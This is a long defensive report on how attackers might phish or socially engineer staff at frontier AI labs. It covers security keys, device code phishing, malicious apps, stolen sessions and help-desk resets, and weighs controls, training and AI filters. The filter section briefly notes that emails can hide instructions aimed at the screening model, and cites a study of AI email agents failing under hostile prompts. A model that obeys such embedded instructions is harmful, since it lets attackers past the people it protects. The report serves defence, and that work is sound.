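1. The lab's site sends a challenge, which is a new random number at least 16 bytes long.
2. The browser records the challenge and the origin, meaning the address of the page Mara is actually on. It then computes a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes.
3. Mara touches her security key, and may also enter a PIN. The device signs a hash of the site's domain together with the browser's hash.
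4. The lab's site checks that the challenge is the one it sent, that the domain and the origin are its own, and that the signature fits Mara's public key.

In symbols, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining data end to end:

signature = Sign(private key, H(domain) ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ H(browser's record))

The flags show whether Mara touched the device and whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint. The counter can rise with each use, which helps the site detect a cloned device. Because the challenge is different every time, an attacker who records one signature can't use it for another login.

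### Where does the relay fail?

Suppose Mara has a security key and the service tries the same attack. She reaches lab-login.example and trusts it. The service's software opens the real login page, receives a challenge and passes it to her browser through the copy.

If the copy asks for a signature for lab.example, the browser blocks the request because the page is on a different domain. A company can let several of its own domains share keys, but it must list those domains on its real site, where the service can't add to the list.

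The copy could request a signature for lab-login.example instead, but Mara's device has no key for that domain. Even if she registered one there, the lab wouldn't have the matching public key, so its site would reject the signature.

Even if a faulty device signed for the wrong domain, the browser's record would still give lab-login.example as the origin, and the lab's site would refuse the login. The service can't change the address in the record without altering the hash and invalidating the signature.

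Mara can't give the signature away by accident either, because she never sees it. She can't type it into a form or read it to a caller, even one who sounds like the chief executive. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in, and adds that it doesn't matter how that person reached the fake page. If a language model doubled the click rate, twice as many people would reach the fake page. Some might type in their passwords, but none could complete a login for the attacker through that page.

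The guarantee covers everything on the lab's domain, so W3C warns that malicious code on a genuine page could undo it. An attacker who fraudulently obtained a security certificate for the lab's real domain might also be able to relay a login. NIST therefore considers it more secure to make each signature valid for only one encrypted connection, as the smart cards that US government staff carry do. Both ways of getting past WebAuthn require a technical break-in, so a more persuasive email wouldn't help.

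Registration is more vulnerable than login. According to W3C, someone who intercepts registration can put their own key on the account in place of the user's. In the standard's example for employers, the company reduces this risk by mailing a security key that it has already set up and sending a temporary PIN separately.

### Has it worked in practice?

The best-known evidence comes from Google, which in early 2017 began requiring all staff to use security keys instead of one-time codes from an app. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the change.

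About 85,000 people over a year and a half make roughly 127,500 employee-years. With no takeovers in that time, a rough calculation puts the true rate probably below about one in 42,000 per employee per year (a standard rule sets the upper limit at three divided by the number of observations, here employee-years). At that limit, a 5,000-person lab would lose, on average, one account about every eight years.

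However, Google said only that it had no "reported or confirmed" takeovers, and spies try to keep theirs from being detected. It also didn't say how many takeovers there were when staff used codes, so we can't tell from its statement how much the keys reduced them.

An attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, shows more clearly how security keys work in practice. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages within one minute (Cloudflare, 2022). The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, on a domain that the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page sent each password to the attacker immediately and was built to ask for a one-time code next.

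Employees began reporting the messages almost immediately, and the security team warned everyone within ten minutes. Even so, three of the 76 recipients, about 4 percent, had typed in their passwords.

Cloudflare's logs show that the attacker tried to log in with the correct password but failed without a security key. According to a later post by Cloudflare (2022), the company had accepted only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021. It also required them for every application. If one internal system had accepted a code instead, the attacker could have tried the stolen passwords there.

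The same attacker targeted Twilio, a communications company, at around the same time, and Twilio disclosed a breach. The comparison suggests that the login method mattered, but the two companies differed in other ways too. Cloudflare also sells security products and used its account of the attack to promote them. The failed logins at Cloudflare are stronger evidence than the comparison because they show where the attack stopped.

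Both cases predate today's language models, but better-written messages would not have changed the outcome at Cloudflare. If all 76 people had typed in their passwords, the attacker would still have had no valid signature from any of their keys. After the login, the phishing page would also have offered a download that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Nobody got that far, and Cloudflare says its other software would have blocked the installation.

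Attackers still use relays against people who may not have such keys. TA419 used one when it impersonated an Anthropic employee in 2026. The Russian-linked group GTG-20006 mainly used device code phishing, which needs no fake login page. Neither case shows how often security keys succeed, but both are consistent with attackers choosing methods the keys don't block or targets they don't protect.

### Does it matter where the key is stored?

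A hardware-bound key stays inside one device, either a separate security key or a protected chip in a phone or laptop. A synced passkey is copied through a cloud account to all of its owner's devices. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* treats properly configured synced passkeys as phishing-resistant because each still works only on the domain that created it. The two types differ in how an attacker could obtain the key by means other than phishing.

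| | Hardware-bound key | Synced passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a relay attack | Yes | Yes |
| Where the private key is | In one device | In a cloud account and on the devices connected to it |
| How someone else could get it | By taking the device, and usually learning its PIN | By getting into the cloud account, or by having the owner share it |
| What happens if the device is lost | The owner needs a spare key | The owner can restore it from the cloud |

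Attackers can still use deception to obtain synced passkeys. Suppose Mara's passkey for the lab is in her personal cloud account. The service can't capture it with a fake login page, but it might get into the account by persuading the cloud provider that it is Mara and has lost her phone. Some systems also let people share passkeys, so the service could convincingly pose as a colleague and ask her for a copy. A lab can prevent much of this by allowing passkeys only on devices and cloud accounts that it manages, with sharing switched off.

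Hardware-bound keys also protect better against malicious software, which can't copy a private key out of a protected chip. If the device requires a touch for each login, the software can't start a new login unnoticed either.

A lab can tell the two kinds of key apart when someone registers one, because a WebAuthn flag shows whether the key can sync. The flag can't change later. The lab's site can refuse any key that can sync. Because a device could falsify the flag, the site can also require attestation, a signed statement from the manufacturer identifying the device's model.

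The main drawback of hardware-bound keys is that people lose them. W3C recommends registering more than one for each account. KrebsOnSecurity put the price of a basic key at $20 in 2018. At that price, two keys for each of 5,000 employees would cost about $200,000, which is very little for a frontier lab. Synced passkeys are more convenient and still far safer than codes, so a lab could reasonably accept them for ordinary staff on managed devices and require hardware-bound keys for anyone who can reach the weights, reset accounts or approve access.

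When someone uses a passkey on their phone to log in on a computer, the computer displays a QR code for the phone to scan. If scanning were enough, an attacker could start a login on their own computer, send Mara the code, and get into her account when she used her passkey. The phone and computer must therefore also detect each other by a short-range signal such as Bluetooth. NIST limits the range to 240 metres, which is generous but still rules out an attacker in another country.

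### What do the US government and the labs require?

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, July 2025) contains the current US rules. Its chapter *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets out three levels of login security.

| Level | Phishing-resistant login | Synced passkeys | Longest time before logging in again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optional | Allowed | 30 days, recommended |
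| 2 | The site must offer it | Allowed | 24 hours, recommended |
| 3 | Required | Not allowed | 12 hours, required |

Offering phishing-resistant login protects an organisation much less than requiring it, because attackers can target whoever still uses codes. The guidelines are therefore stricter for the US government's own systems, and federal agencies must make staff, contractors and partners use phishing-resistant authentication even at level 2. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has urged all organisations to adopt it since 2022, and recommends push approvals that require the user to enter a number only as a stopgap.

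These rules don't bind private labs, but they are a useful benchmark. Their coverage of contractors is especially relevant to a company like Anthropic, which has had tens of thousands of contractors on its feedback platforms. Level 3 is the natural choice for systems that hold weights. It goes further than RAND's SL2, which specifies hardware keys for sensitive access but gives less detail on how long a login may last.

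OpenAI has said more about its customers' logins than about its own. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys. The setting also turns off account recovery by email or text message, and OpenAI's support staff can't restore access for anyone who uses it. This makes it harder for an impostor to talk their way into an account, but a customer who loses every key and recovery code can't get back in.

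From June 2026 OpenAI required the setting for individuals with access to its most capable cybersecurity models. Organisations could instead confirm that their own logins were phishing-resistant. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the security-key standards, describes a stricter requirement for a physical key. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that such accounts need credentials that nobody can copy or sync. Yubico makes security keys and has an interest in that conclusion, but NIST's level 3 supports it for the most sensitive systems.

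OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention how its own employees log in. The public evidence is a press release in which Yubico says OpenAI already used its keys to protect staff and infrastructure from phishing. Biometric Update reports the same thing, probably based on that release. Yubico's statement could mean that every employee needs a key for every login, or only that some employees need one for some systems.

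Anthropic has described its security mainly in terms of what happens after someone logs in. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) highlights measures including limits on outgoing traffic, control over the software on staff devices, and two-party authorisation. Anthropic designed these measures to protect model weights from non-state attackers.

Google has been the most explicit. Eight years ago, it told KrebsOnSecurity that all account access at the company was based on security keys. If that rule still applies, it should cover Google DeepMind, which is now part of Google.

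## How do attackers get in when the login cannot be phished?

Attackers persuade someone to let them in by a route the security key doesn't protect. An employee might approve the attacker's sign-in on the genuine login page, connect a malicious app, or run a file that copies an open session. A help desk might replace the employee's key with the attacker's. Some attackers need no login because the victim sends them what they want. A lab can close most of these routes with settings and rules, but many of these restrictions slow down legitimate work.

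### Approving an attacker's sign-in

Televisions and printers have no convenient way to type a password. To sign in on one, the user reads a short code from its screen, opens the login page on a phone or laptop, and enters the code there. The login service then sends the device the tokens that keep it signed in. In device code phishing, the attacker starts this kind of sign-in on their own computer and sends the code to the victim.

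Mara, the engineer in the earlier example, might receive an invitation to a video meeting with Pellworth that includes a "meeting ID". She enters it on the lab's real login page and touches her security key. The domain is correct, so the key produces a valid signature. But the ID is a code from the intelligence service's computer, so the tokens go there. Passkey logins by QR code prevent this by requiring the phone and computer to be close together. This way of signing in with a code, called the device code flow, has no such check.

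Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had used the method since August 2024 against governments, defence companies, universities and others on several continents. Its operators probably contacted targets on WhatsApp, Signal or Teams, posing as a prominent person relevant to the target. After building rapport, they emailed an invitation to an online meeting. Once inside an account, they searched its messages for words such as "password", "admin" and "secret", and sent similar lures to the victim's colleagues. In July 2026 Microsoft concluded that Storm-2372 was part of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that public reporting also links to GTG-20006.

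Microsoft did not report any use of AI by Storm-2372, so the technique works without it. AI and automation have since made it easier to use widely. A device code expires after 15 minutes, so a code sent by email fails if the victim opens the message later. In a campaign Microsoft described in April 2026, the attackers' web page requested a new code whenever a victim clicked. The attackers used generative AI to write emails suited to each victim's job, then used automated tools to pick out the people in financial or executive roles. Microsoft said this campaign succeeded more often than traditional ones but gave no success rate. It credited the automation and the fresh codes rather than the writing.

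Criminals can also rent the whole system. *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a service called EvilTokens cost $1,500 up front and $500 a month, and that its customers got into more than 12,000 inboxes in seven months. Even RAND's OC2 attacker, with $10,000 to spend, could afford that. The service included an AI assistant that read stolen mail to work out who approved payments and who trusted whom. A spy could use the same kind of assistant to work out who approves access to model weights. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) announced in September that the company and its partners had disrupted the service. Others remain, including Kali365, which the FBI warned about in May in *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026).

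Kali365 appeared again in November 2026, in a campaign that used the labs' names as bait. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* reports that the security company Push Security found websites for nonexistent events, including an OpenAI livestream and an Anthropic presentation at a cloud-computing conference. The sites offered visitors rewards for signing in, such as a free ChatGPT Pro subscription.

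Visitors who chose to sign in with Google reached a relay page, which a security key would have defeated, but those who chose Microsoft first received a device code, which a key would not have stopped. Push Security didn't know how people reached the sites, and nobody has reported that lab staff were among the targets. The pretext would suit lab staff, though, since AI researchers get many genuine invitations to events like these.

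Removing the intruder takes more than a password reset. Storm-2372 began registering its own computers as victims' work devices in February 2025, and GTG-20006 later used AI to automate the same step. KBY Technologies' *Device Code Phishing* reports that the security firm Huntress found 468 rogue devices at 305 organisations in November 2026. The devices kept working after a password reset because the attackers had obtained their tokens without using the password. Elastic's *Entra ID AiTM Phishing-Kit Chain Detected* advises deleting the device before ending the user's sessions, because ending the sessions does not revoke the device's tokens either. Microsoft says some access can still last for up to an hour after these steps, so it recommends temporarily disabling the account.

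The best control is to block device code sign-ins. Huntress' *What is Device Code Phishing?* warns that introducing security keys does not block them automatically. Most organisations would lose little by blocking them, and Microsoft's *Managed policies* notes that customers rarely use these sign-ins while attackers use them often. But some equipment depends on them. Neowin's *Microsoft changes hit Teams Android devices* reports that when Microsoft switched on a blocking policy, it signed out Android meeting-room devices and phones that administrators had not exempted.

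Blocking the device code flow may be harder for a lab than for most companies. TrustedSec's *The New Hotness in Phishing Device Code Attacks in M365* lists command-line tools for managing cloud services and computing clusters among the flow's legitimate uses. The engineers who run a lab's clusters are therefore the most likely to ask for an exception, and they are also among the people a spy would most like to deceive. The lab should move them to tools that open an ordinary login page on the same machine, and limit any remaining exceptions to named accounts.

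### Connecting a malicious app

Many online services let users connect outside apps, such as a calendar tool that reads their email. The user approves the app once, and the service gives it its own access token. An attacker can therefore ask an employee to approve a malicious app instead of asking for a password. A security key doesn't prevent this, because the employee has already logged in properly and the app uses its token instead of logging in.

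A campaign of this kind in 2025 targeted companies that use Salesforce, an online system for managing customer records. Google's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) attributes it to UNC6040, a criminal group whose members phoned employees and posed as IT support. The caller directed the employee to Salesforce's real page for connecting apps and had them enter a code, which linked the company's records to a data-export program controlled by the attackers. The attackers sometimes named the program "My Ticket Portal" to match the story they told on the phone.

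In June 2025, the attackers copied data from one of Google's own Salesforce systems, which held records on small and medium businesses, before Google cut off their access. Google said they got only basic information, such as business names and contact details, and that most of it was already public.

Even Google, a pioneer of security keys, lost data this way, but that doesn't show that anyone got past a key. Google said only that the activity was similar to the rest of the campaign, and did not say what the caller asked for or how staff logged in to that system. In some of the other intrusions, the callers also asked for passwords and one-time codes, which a strict key requirement would have made useless.

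This attack resembles device code phishing because it uses a connection code, but a lab that blocks device codes in its own login system may still be exposed. The supplier runs the page where the employee enters the code, so the lab has to change the settings at each supplier.

Google did not report any use of AI in these calls. Automated callers and cloned voices could let a group phone many more people in more languages. UNC6040 often targeted English-speaking branches of multinational companies, which may partly reflect the languages its callers spoke.

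Requiring central approval for new apps blocks most of these attacks. If only a few administrators can connect new apps, an ordinary employee can't do what the caller asks, however convincing the call is. The attacker has to deceive an administrator, who should know that real IT staff don't set up apps by phone. But employees can't try new tools without approval, and a slow approval process will tempt them to use personal accounts instead.

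Attackers can also hijack an app after an organisation has approved it. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secrets that apps use to prove their identity. With a working secret, the agents could act inside an organisation through an approved app without deceiving anyone. A lab can limit the damage by giving each app access to as little data as possible. It can also set alerts for large exports and accept connections only from known network addresses, which Google recommends for Salesforce. One UNC6040 attacker who copied data in small batches had taken only about 10 percent of it when the victim noticed.

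### Stealing an open session

After Mara logs in, her browser holds a session token so that she doesn't have to touch her security key for every page. Malware on her computer can copy the token, and the attacker can load it into another browser. The attacker can then use the lab's site as Mara, without her key, until the session ends.

Such malware is common. Microsoft describes one campaign that offered a nonexistent "AI Windows plugin", probably on free film-streaming sites. It targeted more than 66,000 devices on a single day in March 2026 and installed Vidar, a program that steals information. Most of the devices probably belonged to consumers, but a lab is still at risk if its staff sometimes read work email on a home computer.

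Attackers use stolen tokens against organisations. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) reports that attackers who did this also registered 48 rogue devices. AI mainly helps attackers after they break in, as it did in the ShinyHunters case described earlier.

Shorter sessions give attackers less time to use a stolen token. If a session lasts 30 days, a token stolen at a random moment has 15 days left on average. With the 12-hour limit in NIST's level 3, it has six hours, which is still plenty of time to register a new device or search a mailbox.

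A device-bound session is a better answer. Google has been developing a version for Chrome called Device Bound Session Credentials. At login, the browser creates a pair of linked keys and stores the private key in a protected chip where one is available. The site issues a token that lasts only a few minutes. To renew it, the browser has to sign a new challenge with the private key, which malware can't copy out of the chip. A thief who copies the token therefore loses access when it expires.

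Binding only works on sites that support it, so an old internal tool may still accept copied tokens. Malware that stays on Mara's laptop can use the session from there without copying anything. Binding also doesn't stop device code phishing, because the login service ties the session to the device that requested it, which is the attacker's. The rogue devices that Huntress found had tokens of this kind.

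### Falling back to a weaker login

Many companies introduce security keys but keep codes or push approvals for people who have left their key at home. An attacker can build a relay page that offers only the weaker method. Mara's key can't prevent this because she doesn't use it, and she may assume that the missing key prompt is a temporary fault.

AI adds little here beyond a better message to lure the target to the phishing page. The defense is to remove the weaker login methods from every account and application, as Cloudflare had done before the 2022 attack.

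Some fallbacks are easy to overlook. Older email programs, for instance, may use login methods that can't ask for a second proof of identity. Microsoft introduced a policy to block these at the same time as its policy against device codes. Settings can also fail without anyone noticing. Huntress' *Railway. LSHIY. Different Auth Flows, but the Same Lesson We Keep Skipping* attributes two successful campaigns partly to access policies that "looked correct but weren't". Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* says that about a quarter of the customers who had paid for Microsoft's tool for setting such policies had not set it up. A lab should therefore regularly try each forbidden login method to check that it is blocked.

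Removing fallbacks also locks out anyone who loses their key. They have to ask the help desk for access, which makes the help desk a more attractive target.

### Persuading someone to replace the key

Help desks restore access for people who can't log in, so an attacker can pose as someone who is locked out. If the help desk believes the story, it removes that person's key and lets the attacker register a new one. The attacker then has a valid key for the real site.

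The attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 shows how much damage impersonation can do. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers got in by impersonating someone and that a third party was involved. Press reports said they had deceived an IT help desk. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in profit. Attackers hit another retailer, the Co-op, around the same time, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to review how their help desks reset passwords. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI.

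An impostor could use an AI-cloned voice to convince a help-desk worker who knows the employee. More often, the worker doesn't know the employee and instead asks questions, such as who their manager is or when they joined. The impostor can answer many of these from a profile that AI has compiled automatically.

Attackers can also call employees and pose as the help desk. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a scheme in which the caller offers to help the employee set up a passkey and sends them to an imitation of Microsoft's setup page. Meanwhile, the attacker registers their own passkey on the employee's account, according to SC Media's *Okta warns of vishing scheme that extorts data*. Since May 2026, companies have been able to have Microsoft prompt their staff to set up passkeys, which makes the call well timed.

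Okta, which sells login systems, had not itself seen any of these takeovers succeed, since the fake page doesn't work with Okta's logins. But *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes intrusions in which attackers used this pretext, added their own login methods, and then reached email and stored files. The employees were most vulnerable just before they got the protection. A lab can avoid this period of vulnerability by handing out keys in person on a new employee's first day and requiring an existing key to register another.

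The safest way for someone who has lost every key to regain access is to show identity documents in person. Staff who live far from an office could ask a colleague who knows them to log in with the colleague's own key and confirm the request. An attacker would then have to deceive the colleague too, but a good deepfake might do that, so anyone with access to the weights should have to appear in person. Any outside company that runs the help desk must also follow these rules.

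Giving everyone a spare key makes in-person recovery rare enough to be practical. Suppose 5 percent of keys go missing each year. At a 5,000-person lab where everyone has one key, 250 people a year would need recovery. If everyone had two keys and lost them independently, only about 13 people would lose both in the same year (5,000 × 0.05²). The number would be higher if some people kept both keys in one bag, but a lab could still easily meet everyone who needed recovery face to face.

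### Persuading someone to run a file or command

An employee who runs an attacker's program gives it whatever access the employee has at that moment. If Mara is already logged in, the program doesn't need her key. Attackers got into the computers of the Axios maintainer and the Binance engineers this way. In a variant called ClickFix, a web page displays a fake error or security check and tells the visitor to get past it by pasting a command into their computer. Engineers paste commands from web pages every day, so the request may not strike them as odd.

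The most relevant example for AI staff began on 24 April 2026, within hours of the preview of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. Microsoft found that an attacker had set up a fake DeepSeek page on GitHub in about 45 minutes, with the real logo and genuine test results. The page offered an installer that carried the Vidar malware. Four days later, a Bing search for the model's weights on GitHub listed the fake page first, above the official page on another site. The same malware also appeared under names such as Claude Code and GPT-5.5.

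Many people at a frontier lab would want to try a rival's new model on the day it came out, so the attacker didn't have to find or contact them. They would search for the model themselves. The page also included a file aimed at AI-assisted search engines, and Microsoft lists AI-assisted results among the ways people found the page. So an AI system can help an attacker by recommending a malicious download, even if the attacker didn't use AI to write anything. Microsoft did not say whether any lab staff installed the download.

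The strongest control is to let work computers run only software that the lab has approved. That would stop the fake installer and many ClickFix commands. It works well for a legal department but would seriously inconvenience researchers, who write and download new code all day. They need somewhere to run it, such as a separate machine with no lab accounts and no connection to internal systems.

### Asking for something that needs no login

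Sometimes the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment or information, which is known as business email compromise. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) mentions an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That averages 1.6 people per organisation, so most recipients had few colleagues, if any, who had also received it and could warn them.

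In a newer version, attackers invite employees to work in an account that the attackers control. Jennings (2026), in *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023*, describes how someone created an OpenAI organisation (a shared company account) called "Push Security Inc" and invited several of Push Security's employees to join. The inviter's account used the name of the company's chief executive, and the organisation already had a payment card attached. The invitations came from OpenAI's real email address. To investigate, Jennings accepted one with a single click and didn't have to enter a password.

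Jennings thinks the attacker hoped staff would start using the account for work. As its administrator, the attacker might then have seen source code and internal documents that employees pasted into their prompts. The security team spotted the attempt at once, and nobody else had joined. Only one line of the email warned that the inviter's address didn't match the company's.

At Mara's lab, the attacker could create a shared workspace in Pellworth's name and ask her to post error logs there. No login setting prevents her from doing so. A model could also answer her questions for weeks in the tone of a patient support engineer.

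A lab can tell staff to check every such invitation through an internal channel before accepting it, and use software that reports which outside workspaces they join. Two-party authorisation is more dependable for actions such as copying a weight file, but it doesn't protect information that staff pass on.

### How far does a rule about machines go?

A lab can also defend against several of these routes at once by refusing every session that doesn't come from a machine it manages, meaning one it has issued, set up and can identify by a key in the machine's chip. A spy abroad may have Mara's token or a newly reset account, but not her laptop. The rule also keeps infected home computers away from the lab's systems.

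The rule has to check the machine that will use the session, not the one on which the employee approved it, or it won't stop device code phishing. It also has to require more than registration because, as KBY Technologies points out, a rogue device of the kind Huntress found may pass as a known one. Requiring a second proof of identity before anyone registers a device doesn't solve this. Wiz's *How to Spot and Stop Rogue Device Joins* explains that a phished token already counts as having passed that check. The simplest solution for a lab is to let only its IT department add machines.

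The rule doesn't cover connected apps, because they run on other companies' servers. Contractors are a harder problem. A lab can afford laptops for 5,000 employees, but Anthropic had about 50,000 people on its feedback platforms, and most of them presumably used their own computers. A lab could issue machines to the few contractors who work with unreleased models and block the other contractors' accounts from internal systems.

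In the table, "yes" means the control stops the route if the lab applies it everywhere. "Partly" means the control blocks some versions of the attack or limits what the attacker gains.

| Route | Block unused sign-in flows | Approve apps centrally | Bind sessions to a device | Admit only managed machines | Remove fallbacks | Recover in person or through a second employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
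| Device code phishing | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it checks the machine that gets the session | No | No |
| Malicious connected app | Partly | Yes, unless someone hijacks an approved app | No | No | No | No |
| Stolen session token | No | No | Yes, once the copied token expires | Yes, if it checks throughout the session | No | No |
| Weaker login method | Partly, for old login methods | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
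| Help-desk reset or new key | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, unless the second employee is deceived too |
| Running a file or command | No | No | Partly | Partly, if the machines run only approved software | No | No |
| Request that needs no login | No | No | No | No | No | No |

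## Which other defences reduce the risk?

Limits on access reduce the risk most, because they still work after an attacker has deceived someone. Training lowers click rates only slightly. AI filters can catch many deceptive emails, but they also flag legitimate ones, and they don't cover phone calls or messages to personal accounts. Publishing less about staff gives attackers less information to use, but a lab that recruits and publishes openly can't hide much.

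### Does training help?

In the strongest trial so far, phishing training cut the click rate by less than two percentage points. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a 2023 study of 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital randomly divided the employees into five groups, and each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Four groups saw some kind of training page whenever they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error message.

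Across the ten emails in the trial, the average click rate was 13.8 percent for the untrained group and 12.0 percent for the trained groups, a gap of 1.7 points before rounding. If an attacker emails ten people, that difference lowers the chance that at least one clicks from 77 to 72 percent. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. About 2 percent of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about the vacation policy.

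People completed only 24 percent of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of later clicking than those who received one but didn't complete it. They may have been more careful to begin with, though Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among people who completed a static page. The hospital's compulsory yearly course had no measurable effect. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

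Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated the test at a financial technology company with 12,511 employees. Trained staff clicked on 10.5 percent of emails and untrained staff on 9.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit as large as the one at the hospital. Training seemed to help more with the hardest emails, which had few visible flaws and fitted the recipient's work. This would matter for well-written AI phishing, but probably fewer than 200 untrained people received those emails.

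*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of test emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter.

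Compulsory courses may work better than a page that people can close. But the study had no untrained group, and the emails changed over the year. Between 0 and 36 percent of recipients fell for any given email, so a run of less convincing emails could have produced the same decline.

About 70 percent of people who fell for one email did not fall for another, which Tóth and colleagues also credit to the training. Chance alone would produce a similar figure. If everyone had a 5.1 percent chance (the study's average) of falling for each of ten emails, and nobody learned anything, 78 percent of those who fell for any would have fallen for exactly one. A more useful finding for a fast-growing lab is that new employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about 25 percent of the successful attacks.

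Training people after they click on a test phishing email might backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed test emails sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking on the next test email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, possibly because people grow bolder when a mistake has no consequences. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Pages that appealed to emotion or explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the increase.

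Staff who report phishing emails can protect a lab even when training doesn't reduce clicks. At the financial company, 17 of the test emails drew both clicks and reports, and for nine of them the first report came before the first click. It typically came about half an hour earlier, so a security team would need to remove the other copies quickly, probably automatically. Training didn't reliably increase reporting either (9.7 percent of trained staff reported the email, against 8.9 percent of untrained staff). A lab may gain more from an easy reporting button and a fast response than from another course.

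### Can AI filters catch AI-written emails?

Some models are very good at recognising phishing, including phishing that other models wrote. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97 percent of the phishing emails, including all 51 that were AI-written and aimed at real people. The ten it missed were all everyday phishing emails, which one would expect to be easiest to spot.

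Claude raised no false alarms, but 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 percent of legitimate emails would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 18. The choice of model also made a large difference. GPT-4o caught only 15 percent of the same 51 emails and wrongly flagged 2 of the 18 legitimate ones.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives a better idea of how often models raise false alarms. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

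| Model | Phishing caught, in English | Honest emails flagged, in English | Honest emails flagged, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 9 | 4 of 170 (2.4%) | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 9 | 17 of 170 (10.0%) | 14.1% |
| Grok-3 | 9 of 9 | 41 of 170 (24.1%) | 44.7% |

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when nearly all email is legitimate. Suppose the staff of a 5,000-person lab receive 150,000 emails a day, of which 15 are targeted phishing. A filter with Claude Sonnet 4's detection and false-alarm rates for English email would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 3,600 legitimate emails, so roughly one alert in 270 would be real. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 150 false alarms a day.

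A lab therefore can't block every email the model suspects or have people read them all. It could block only the most suspicious ones, and add a warning to the other suspected emails or open their links in an isolated browser. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Screening all 150,000 emails would cost $450 to $1,350 a day, based on Heiding and colleagues' estimate of $3 to $9 per thousand.

Some phishing will still get through. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if filtering is 99.9 percent successful, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could reach staff.

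Attackers can also adapt to the filter. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which neither ordinary email filters nor model-based detectors adequately defended against phishing reworded by AI agents. An email can contain hidden instructions to the model that screens it.

The lab's instructions to the model also affect how well it performs. The models Heiding and colleagues tested did significantly better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that AI email agents could fail more than 97 percent of the time under the worst instructions its researchers devised.

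A lab's filter can read only messages that pass through the lab's systems. It would have missed the fake recruiter who approached the Binance engineer on a recruitment platform. Calls to Mara's mobile go through her phone company, so the lab has no text to scan and cannot intervene before she answers. The lab could ask to monitor her personal accounts and calls, but this would seriously intrude on her privacy and that of the people who write to her. Blocking known malicious pages on work computers is more reasonable, and it helps no matter how the link arrived.

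A harmless first message, like TA419's polite invitations, is also hard to catch. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude often gave the sender's details as its reason for suspicion, but those details are genuine if an attacker writes from a colleague's real account.

### Should labs publish less about their staff?

Czybik and colleagues recommend that organisations limit unnecessary personal details, but accept that universities and public bodies can't remove everyone's name, role and address. Their experiment only partly supports this advice, because the people with the longest public profiles clicked about half as often as the others. Removing some facts from a long profile may therefore achieve nothing, or even make the profile easier for a weak model to use.

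Removing everything attackers could use to tailor emails might help more. On the fairest comparison in that experiment, tailoring added about 4.5 clicks per hundred emails, so a lab might prevent up to that many, more than twice the effect of training at the hospital. But a lab that publishes research can't get close to that, because old papers and recorded talks stay public. An author list alone gives attackers the name of a colleague and a shared project, which made emails noticeably more convincing in Francia and colleagues' survey.

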